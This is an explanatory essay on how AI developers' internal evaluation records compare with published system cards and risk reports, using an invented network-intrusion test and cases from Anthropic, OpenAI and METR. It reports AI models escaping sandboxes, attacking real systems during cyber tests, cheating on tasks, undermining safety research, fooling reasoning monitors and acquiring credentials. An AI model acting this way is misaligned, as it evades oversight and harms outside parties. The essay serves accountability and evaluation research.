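# Complete internal AI evaluation results and what developers publish

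## What an evaluation record contains and what a model card reports

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and usually continue afterwards. These tests, called evaluations, may measure how well a model writes software, whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, or how often it misleads users. The company keeps the results and, when it releases the model, publishes some of them in a document called a model card or system card. Most people outside the company have little other information to rely on.

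The evaluation record is everything the developer holds about a test: the tasks, settings, scores, failed runs, excluded results, transcripts, and the decisions the developer based on the test. A transcript is the full log of one attempt by a model at one task, including its actions and, if the developer kept it, its written reasoning. The developer chooses which parts of this record to report in the model card.

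Strictly, a model card describes a model, while a system card describes the model together with its safeguards and tools. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) defends the distinction with the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI sold as a bundle of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's main tests covered only particular models in the bundle, so readers had to work out which results applied to the product. Still, developers use the two names loosely. Google DeepMind's model cards include a good deal of system-level safety material, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats both names as synonyms for "model report".

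Some developers also publish risk reports, often with passages removed, that argue how large the risk from their models is. In August 2026, Anthropic used one to explain why it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. Its later system cards refer to that argument and update it.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, but third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also test models or review the developer's evidence. Two of the best known are METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Both tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside results can differ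 from the developer's own. OpenAI's biological tests put GPT-6.2 Astra at about the level of its predecessor, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, as blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and their colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, were responding to commercial face recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Buyers had no way to learn this before using the systems. A card would break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age with sex. It would also name the intended uses, the test data and the known limits. The paper's two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

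The proposal let developers decide what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the model details section should not force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, and accepted that a company might disclose less than a university group.

*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the later development of system cards. Meta introduced them in 2022, with Instagram's feed ranking as an early example, because it held that a product contains many models and rules that no single model card covers. OpenAI then used the name for its GPT-4 document, which drew on adversarial testing by more than fifty experts. OpenAI admitted in the document that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. With GPT-4o, OpenAI tied the card to release. The card gave the model's risk ratings, and OpenAI's policy ruled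 out deploying a model that still rated as high risk in certain categories after safeguards.

The 2018 card helped a buyer choose a model and avoid misusing it. A system card for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is also the developer's public argument that releasing the model was acceptable. A reader who wants to check that argument needs to know much more about how the tests went.

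The cards grew accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs past page 210. After a summary and a list of contents, it has these parts:

| Part | Pages | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, versions tested, outside testers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, alignment risk |
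| Cyber | 45–58 | Exploiting software flaws, robustness of safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, bias |
| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Malicious use of agents, hidden instructions in material the model reads |
| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Misleading users, honesty, ability to evade safeguards |
| Model welfare assessment | 139–165 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances |
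| Capabilities | 166–205 | Coding, long documents, office work, healthcare, life sciences |
| Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions, a blocklist for one benchmark |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks. The 2018 proposal centered on breaking down results by group, and the nearest equivalents here are seven pages on bias and a short passage on performance in different languages.

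OpenAI's cards have a similar range. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes sections on alignment tests by two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November as a PDF and as a set of web pages with a change log. Anthropic (2026) also condenses each system card, itself a summary, into a table on its Transparency Hub. For the capabilities of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the table only refers readers to the card.

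### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a small company's network without human help. This example and all its numbers are invented, but real cases appear alongside it where developers have published them.

The team starts by writing 55 exercises, then drops 15 that older models already solve or that turn out to be unsolvable, leaving 40. A careful team also writes down, before testing, what score would worry it. The record then contains the task files, the worked solutions, the 15 rejected exercises with the reasons for rejecting them, and the memo on the worrying score.

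Next the team chooses the harness, which is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and scores its answers. It also chooses the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget used to bring out the model's best performance. The record now also includes configuration files, prompts and trial runs with other prompts and budgets.

These settings can determine what a test appears to show. Reed and colleagues give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI ran it with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format that required models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would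 have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology procedures. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored an existing standard.

Then come the attempts. Models do not give the same answer every time, so the team lets the model try each task 10 times. It does this with 3 checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from particular moments in its training, because it wants warning of a dangerous ability before training ends. And it tests each checkpoint with safeguards on and with safeguards off. A safeguards-off result comes from a model without its refusals or filters, and shows what somebody might get out of it after defeating them; with safeguards on, the test comes closer to what an ordinary user would meet. The number of attempts is

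40 tasks × 10 attempts × 3 checkpoints × 2 safeguard settings = 2,400,

and each attempt leaves one transcript.

Real developers also test several versions of a model. Anthropic saves "snapshots" during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Anthropic chose which to use for each test. It labels each result, but the safeguards behind a Mythos 5.1 result remain unclear because the company describes that model as having more permissive safeguards in one passage and none in another. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September includes results for agents without the additional safeguards used in production, and results from a helpful-only variant for a simulated influence campaign. Outside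 testers may receive a different version again. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

A program can then score some tasks by checking whether the model reached a hidden file, while others require a person or another model to read the transcript and judge. The record includes each grade, the instructions to the graders and any cases on which graders disagreed.

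When some runs are faulty, the team has to decide whether to drop them or count them as failures. In the invented test, the final checkpoint makes 400 attempts with safeguards off. The simulated network crashes in 12 of them, and the model succeeds in 97 of the other 388. If the team drops the crashed runs, the success rate is 97/388, or 25.0%. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 97/400, or 24.3%. Either choice is defensible as long as the team records which one it made.

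Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a scoring decision on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved detector found 9 more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them incorrect instead of rerunning the questions, and the best single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. In a rerun, the model might have answered one or two of the questions correctly by legitimate means, so the choice, if anything, lowered its score. Readers know about the decision because Anthropic added a changelog to the card.

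The results now go to internal review. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, where the three stages are research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Such a review produces memos, objections, requests for further tests, and replies to them.

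The evaluation record ends with the release decision and its reasons and conditions. Developers sometimes decide not to release a model, or to delay its release. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It still published a system card, with a section on how it reached the decision.

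By the end, the developer in the example holds 2,400 transcripts and six success rates, each from 400 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 18% | 12% |
| Middle | 31% | 8% |
| Final | 25% | 4% |

A developer may print a single percentage in the model card, such as "the model succeeded in 25% of attempts". The AI Research Center lists what such a figure does not specify, including the model version, prompts, scoring method, exclusions, uncertainty and test date.

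### Why the ratio is not the loss

The ratio of 2,400 transcripts to one figure is a poor guide to how much information is lost, because a reader would learn far more from some transcripts than from others.

Many of the transcripts repeat one another. If the model had failed all 2,400 attempts for lack of skill, most readers would need little more than the sentence "no successes in 2,400 attempts." They might still want a few transcripts to check that the harness worked, since a broken tool also produces a score of zero, but after the first twenty or so, further failures would add very little.

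It would be worse if a developer published 2,399 transcripts but withheld the one in which the model broke out of the simulated network and into a real one, because the most important fact in the record would be missing. Rare events matter in practice too. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes worked around safety checks in internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It also reports that an outside tester once saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed test environment) to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident, which no average score would have revealed, as low in severity.

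An average can also hide a pattern that would be obvious from the transcripts. The 97 successes in the invented test, a 25% success rate, could come from 9 tasks that the model solves every time plus 7 lucky successes on other tasks, or from two or three successes on each of the 40 tasks. In the first case, most of the tasks are close to safe from this model, but in the second, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed at all of them.

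How much a single number leaves out also depends on the reader's question. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports the outcome as one percentage: the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Those two percentages are much of what a reader needs to judge whether the behaviour has become rarer under these conditions, but judging how dangerous the remaining cases are would require reading them, and there are at least 55. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A reader would therefore also want to know how often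 that suspicion came up in the sandbox runs, which can't be worked out from the 3.1% figure.

For similar reasons, a model card's length is a poor guide to how informative it is. Readers can learn more from one line about excluded runs than from ten pages of charts. When a developer adds another benchmark, the card gets longer, but readers may learn nothing more about the test that worries them.

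Missing information matters if it is material, meaning that it would change a reader's conclusion or their confidence in it. In the invented test, the 31% from the middle checkpoint is material because the model was better at breaking into networks halfway through training than at the end, and a reader would want to know whether it had lost the ability or merely stopped showing it. The treatment of the 12 crashed runs moves the result by less than one percentage point, which would change few readers' minds.

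## How information drops out between the record and the published report

No developer could print 2,400 transcripts in a model card, so every card leaves things out. An informed reader can notice some omissions, such as a score given without its computing budget, and ask about them. But readers can't tell from the card whether the developer left out a whole test or never ran it.

The table separates eight kinds of omission and applies them to the invented network test.

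| What drops out | In the invented test | Could a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | The card gives an average of 25% and no results for single tasks | Yes, but not what the average hides |
| A whole test | The developer also tried the model on factory control systems and never mentions it | Only by comparison with an earlier card or a promise |
| The method | The card omits the number of attempts and the computing budget | Yes, with some expertise |
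| One safeguard setting | The card gives 4% with safeguards on and omits the 25% without them | Yes, if the card labels its results |
| A change of version | The developer tests the final checkpoint, trains it for another week and releases the result | Only if the card identifies both versions |
| The report itself, for months or for good | The model goes on sale in March and the card appears in May | Yes, from the dates |
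| A model for internal use | Staff use the model for a year and the public never hears of it | No, unless the developer mentions it |
| Facts the developer has not found | One transcript records an escape into a real network, and nobody has read it | No |

These can overlap, since a single figure may average over many runs, cover one safeguard setting and come from an old checkpoint. The table leaves out redactions because readers can see where a developer has blacked out a passage, and METR has read some of what Anthropic removed.

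### One score from many runs

A score depends on what the tester counts as a success. METR's June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme case. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The same set of attempts then gave three very different results:

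| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting a cheated attempt as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overrates the model if it could not. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around its estimate became very wide.

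METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

METR could have followed its standard method and published only the 11.3-hour figure, but readers could not have worked out the other two figures from it. Stating that cheating counted as failure would have helped a little, but readers would also have needed to know how often the model cheated, and on which tasks, to see that the choice of scoring rule changed the result more than twentyfold.

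Risk labels compress results further. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a persuasion score of "Medium". Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that the model's voice mode scored as low risk and its text mode only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The system card included both findings, so anyone who read past the label could find them.

### Missing tests and missing methods

Readers have to compare a system card with something else to discover that a test is missing. Michael Riegler and colleagues at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in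 a model's training data and may inflate its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the cards that Simula reviewed.

If a test has never appeared in a developer's reports, comparing those reports can't show whether the developer ran it and left it out or never ran it. During cyber tests in 2026, several Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic has since admitted that it had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Readers of its earlier cards could not have known whether it had withheld the result of such a test or had never thought of running one. A developer could remove that doubt by listing the tests it ran but did not report, even without their results.

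Simula's main complaint is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets, or configurations that the public interface does not offer.

I would not treat all of these obstacles as omissions.

When a card omits a secret method, Anthropic could publish it. But when a test is too expensive to repeat, outsiders cannot check the score even if the card describes the test perfectly, though they can judge whether the set-up was reasonable. Simula also reported that, at the time of its analysis, Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order, so the public could not have repeated any test on them, however well the card described it.

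One way to find missing details about methods is to plan a rerun and list every decision the card does not specify, such as the number of attempts or the treatment of crashed runs. Researchers have turned such lists into completeness scores.

Simula's sharpest criticism is about results that the card does include. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Simula objects that Anthropic reported all this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

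A patient reader can still find such results, so they have not dropped out in the sense used in the table. But the effect is much the same for someone who reads only the summary of a card hundreds of pages long.

### Which safeguards and which version

In early 2025, few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared several companies' practices. OpenAI gave both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta published one vague sentence about the chemical, biological and nuclear risks of Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation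 for R1.

Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why both settings matter. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
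|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think o1 and GPT-4o equally worrying, and one who saw only the compliance rates would think o1 as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 knew far more chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more dangerous if somebody got around its refusals. The experiment is weak evidence of how dangerous any of these models was, because Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds arbitrary, and questions mild enough to pass a filter are a rough substitute for testing a model without one.

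Anthropic's practice has changed since then. Samadi notes that its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives prompt-injection success rates with and without safeguards in coding, computer use and web browsing. The cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 also cover more than one setting. The old complaint that Anthropic leaves out one of the two conditions therefore no longer holds for its cards as a whole. It may still hold for a particular test, since a reader can't infer from prompt-injection rates how the model would answer dangerous chemistry questions with its filters off.

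Readers can spot a missing safeguard setting if the card labels its results. A version change is harder to detect, because only the developer can compare the model it tested with the one it sells. According to METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, but for Mythos 5.2, METR tested the stronger early version.

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, using a stronger version than the one they release is the cautious choice. Tests of behaviour have no equivalent cautious choice, because further training may remove an unwanted behaviour or introduce one.

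A developer can also change the product without retraining the model. Simula reports that Anthropic added a background measure to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Customers may then get worse results than they would expect from the card's scores and not know why.

### Late reports and models without a card

Late publication is usually visible and often minor. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and added links to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on 10 February, when the report came out. For a few days, readers had the test results without the company's full argument about whether the model might undermine its work. OpenAI's delay with o3 was more serious. Bowen and colleagues found that, in early 2025, OpenAI was already using o3 to power a product called Deep Research while still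 promising a system card for the model.

Published deadlines make it easier to hold a company to account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a discussion of risk when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, accuses Anthropic of breaking that rule. The accusation may or may not be right, but it was possible only because Anthropic had published the rule.

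The same policy sets a 30-day limit for certain models that the company uses internally, counted from the day it determines that the policy covers the model. Outsiders cannot see when it makes that determination. Anthropic publishes ordinary system cards when it releases a model, so internal use alone does not trigger one.

The public learned of one unreleased model, "Model 2", from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models that it trains and evaluates but does not intend to release.

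The few published scores for Model 2 differ on how far ahead of Mythos 5 it was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that it led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not bother with a broad set of skills. A full card could help settle that question, but Anthropic never collected some of the information it would need for one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not gone through all the tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

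Models without a public card can still harm outsiders. One of the models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's cyber tests was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that its reply did not address the question.

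### What developers do not know about their own records

A developer can publish everything it knows and still mislead readers, because it may not know what its records contain. Two disclosures Anthropic made in 2026 illustrate this.

The instructions for the cybersecurity tests said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own. A week later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described its account of the three incidents as its "current understanding" and promised updates if details changed.

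Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look, and the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently.

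Anthropic published the card for Opus 4.6 the month after that incident and, within days, corrected one benchmark score in it from 70.7% to 70.6%. The card could not mention the break-in because the company took about seven months to find it.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

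The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The same outside partner also built the tests that produced all four, so an incident elsewhere might look different.

A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one it considers most concerning. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was happening in a simulation. The large search did find that transcript, but it might have missed a similar one.

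Anthropic also revised its explanation of transcripts it had already found. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Later, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that model's run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly written that an output came from a real system in only 1% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Readers of the July post could not have detected the missing incident or the mistaken explanation. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its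 analysis.

Readers can ask how a developer searched for incidents. In his September letter, Casar asked which period, models and types of test the scanned runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed the fourth. Unless readers know what the scan covered, they can infer very little from a count of three about how many incidents there were.

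Anthropic's other disclosure concerned filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web, quoting the August risk report, reported about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review, so nobody had a reason to look at the raw transcripts, which still existed.

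After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses in the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5's screening, since people read only 92 transcripts.

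The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company therefore revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. The change did not apply to novel weapons, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, and was separate from the higher rating for misalignment. Anthropic added that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

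In both cases, Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the problem rather than concealing it. It found the fourth incident while preparing to hand its transcripts to an outside investigator, and it publicly corrected its February rating, which a company trying to hide the gap would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and didn't disclose it until September, so ignorance doesn't explain that delay. The disclosure was late, though Anthropic had notified the affected parties by the time it published.

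Anthropic also deliberately withheld one incident from the August risk report, though readers can see that something was redacted. An instance of Mythos 5 that reviewed the draft argued that the company could have published an abstracted version instead of redacting the incident in full.

Other cases fall in between because one team may know something that the rest of the company does not, and whether the company "knew" then depends on whose knowledge counts. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that in late May an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated the significance of this.

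A rule that requires developers to disclose what they know can deal with concealment, but it would not have revealed the filter gap in February, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it. Someone would first have had to ask which traffic the filters covered. Outsiders still depend mostly on the company's account of that episode. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but none of the section on chemical and biological weapons.

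## What reviewers found when they saw unpublished evidence

A few outsiders have read unpublished parts of a developer's evaluation record and then published their opinion of it. METR has done this repeatedly with Anthropic. By November 2026, METR's website listed five reviews of risk reports, all covering Anthropic's.

| Published | Part of Anthropic's case | Unpublished material METR used |
|---|---|---|
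| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, an interview |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research (February 2026 risk report) | A supplement on the evidence, including the questions from a staff survey, plus the March material |
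| October 2026 | Misalignment (August 2026 risk report) | Internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | Automated research (August 2026 risk report) | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |

An ordinary reader of a risk report can only guess whether the facts missing from it matter. METR could judge whether some of them mattered, but only those Anthropic agreed to share.

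### The passages Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice for duties its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria.

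| Criterion | Question | METR's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much did Anthropic remove, and of what kind? | Fairly little: details of data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Do Anthropic's public reasons hold up? | Yes: the passages could aid misuse or were commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the company's interests reasonably against the public's? | Yes: disclosure would have had marginal or negative value |
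| Materiality | Does the hidden text affect METR's assessment of the claims? | One group of redactions did |

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers could not have checked this themselves, because they cannot see where text was removed without a mark.

The material redactions concerned how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond Claude Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic needed the first comparison to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, and the second to show that its conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. The redacted evidence included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.

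METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, so the final public version mentions that Anthropic shared an estimate with METR but leaves out the figure. METR thought that was appropriate, though it could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic. This was the one group of redactions that mattered, and the public had to trust METR's judgement on it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the five redactions it found. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR considered the intellectual property labels appropriate on the whole, but noted that one of those four passages contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR would also have preferred the public safety label to mention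 operational security. These corrections are small, but readers who cannot see a passage must rely on its label to know why it was redacted.

METR thought that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

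METR had no redactions to assess in its May review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the section still relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of staff. Anthropic had summarised some of this evidence and left out the rest, so it had nothing to redact. The number of redactions in a report therefore doesn't show how much evidence was withheld.

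The four criteria apply only to text that a developer writes and then removes. In both March and May, METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the other unpublished information that Anthropic had shared.

### The facts that never reached the report

Early in the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions on which its own analysis would depend. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm that:

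- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability;
- neither the model nor its earlier checkpoints had deliberately done badly on tests;
- METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance seen inside the company;
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

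METR published the checklist but was not allowed to publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, and asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

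Anthropic initially indicated that training put only negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out without behaving any better, which makes clean transcripts much less reassuring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

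The correction strengthened one of METR's more serious objections, that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Anthropic seems not to have known the corrected information when it drafted the report, so even an unredacted copy would not have contained it.

During the review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered over two dozen questions, some over several rounds of messages. One was about its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by receiving rewards. Anthropic had scanned them for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power, and METR initially had a significant objection to how little information the report gave about the scan.

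Anthropic then privately shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. If the failures were random, the other 96% would be a fair guide to the unscanned ones, but if the scanner failed on the most complicated environments, it may have missed the ones most worth examining. Anthropic's staff did a basic check and found that the unscanned environments did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR kept a minor objection, but the private disclosure left it more reassured than before, even though the disclosure revealed a failure.

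Anthropic also privately disclosed problems with its results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. The company had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

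The omission made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous on that test than Anthropic thought it was. A company that left out facts only to flatter itself would have published this one. The other things that Anthropic told METR privately also pointed in different directions:

| Subject of the private information | Effect on METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Whether models reason openly about cheating on certain impossible tasks (they generally do) | METR withdrew a minor objection |
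| Why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| Changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 | METR doubted that Opus 4.5's behaviour was strong evidence about Opus 4.6 |
| The model's tendency to acquire API keys (credentials for online services), which had no clear source | METR listed it among examples of misaligned behaviour |

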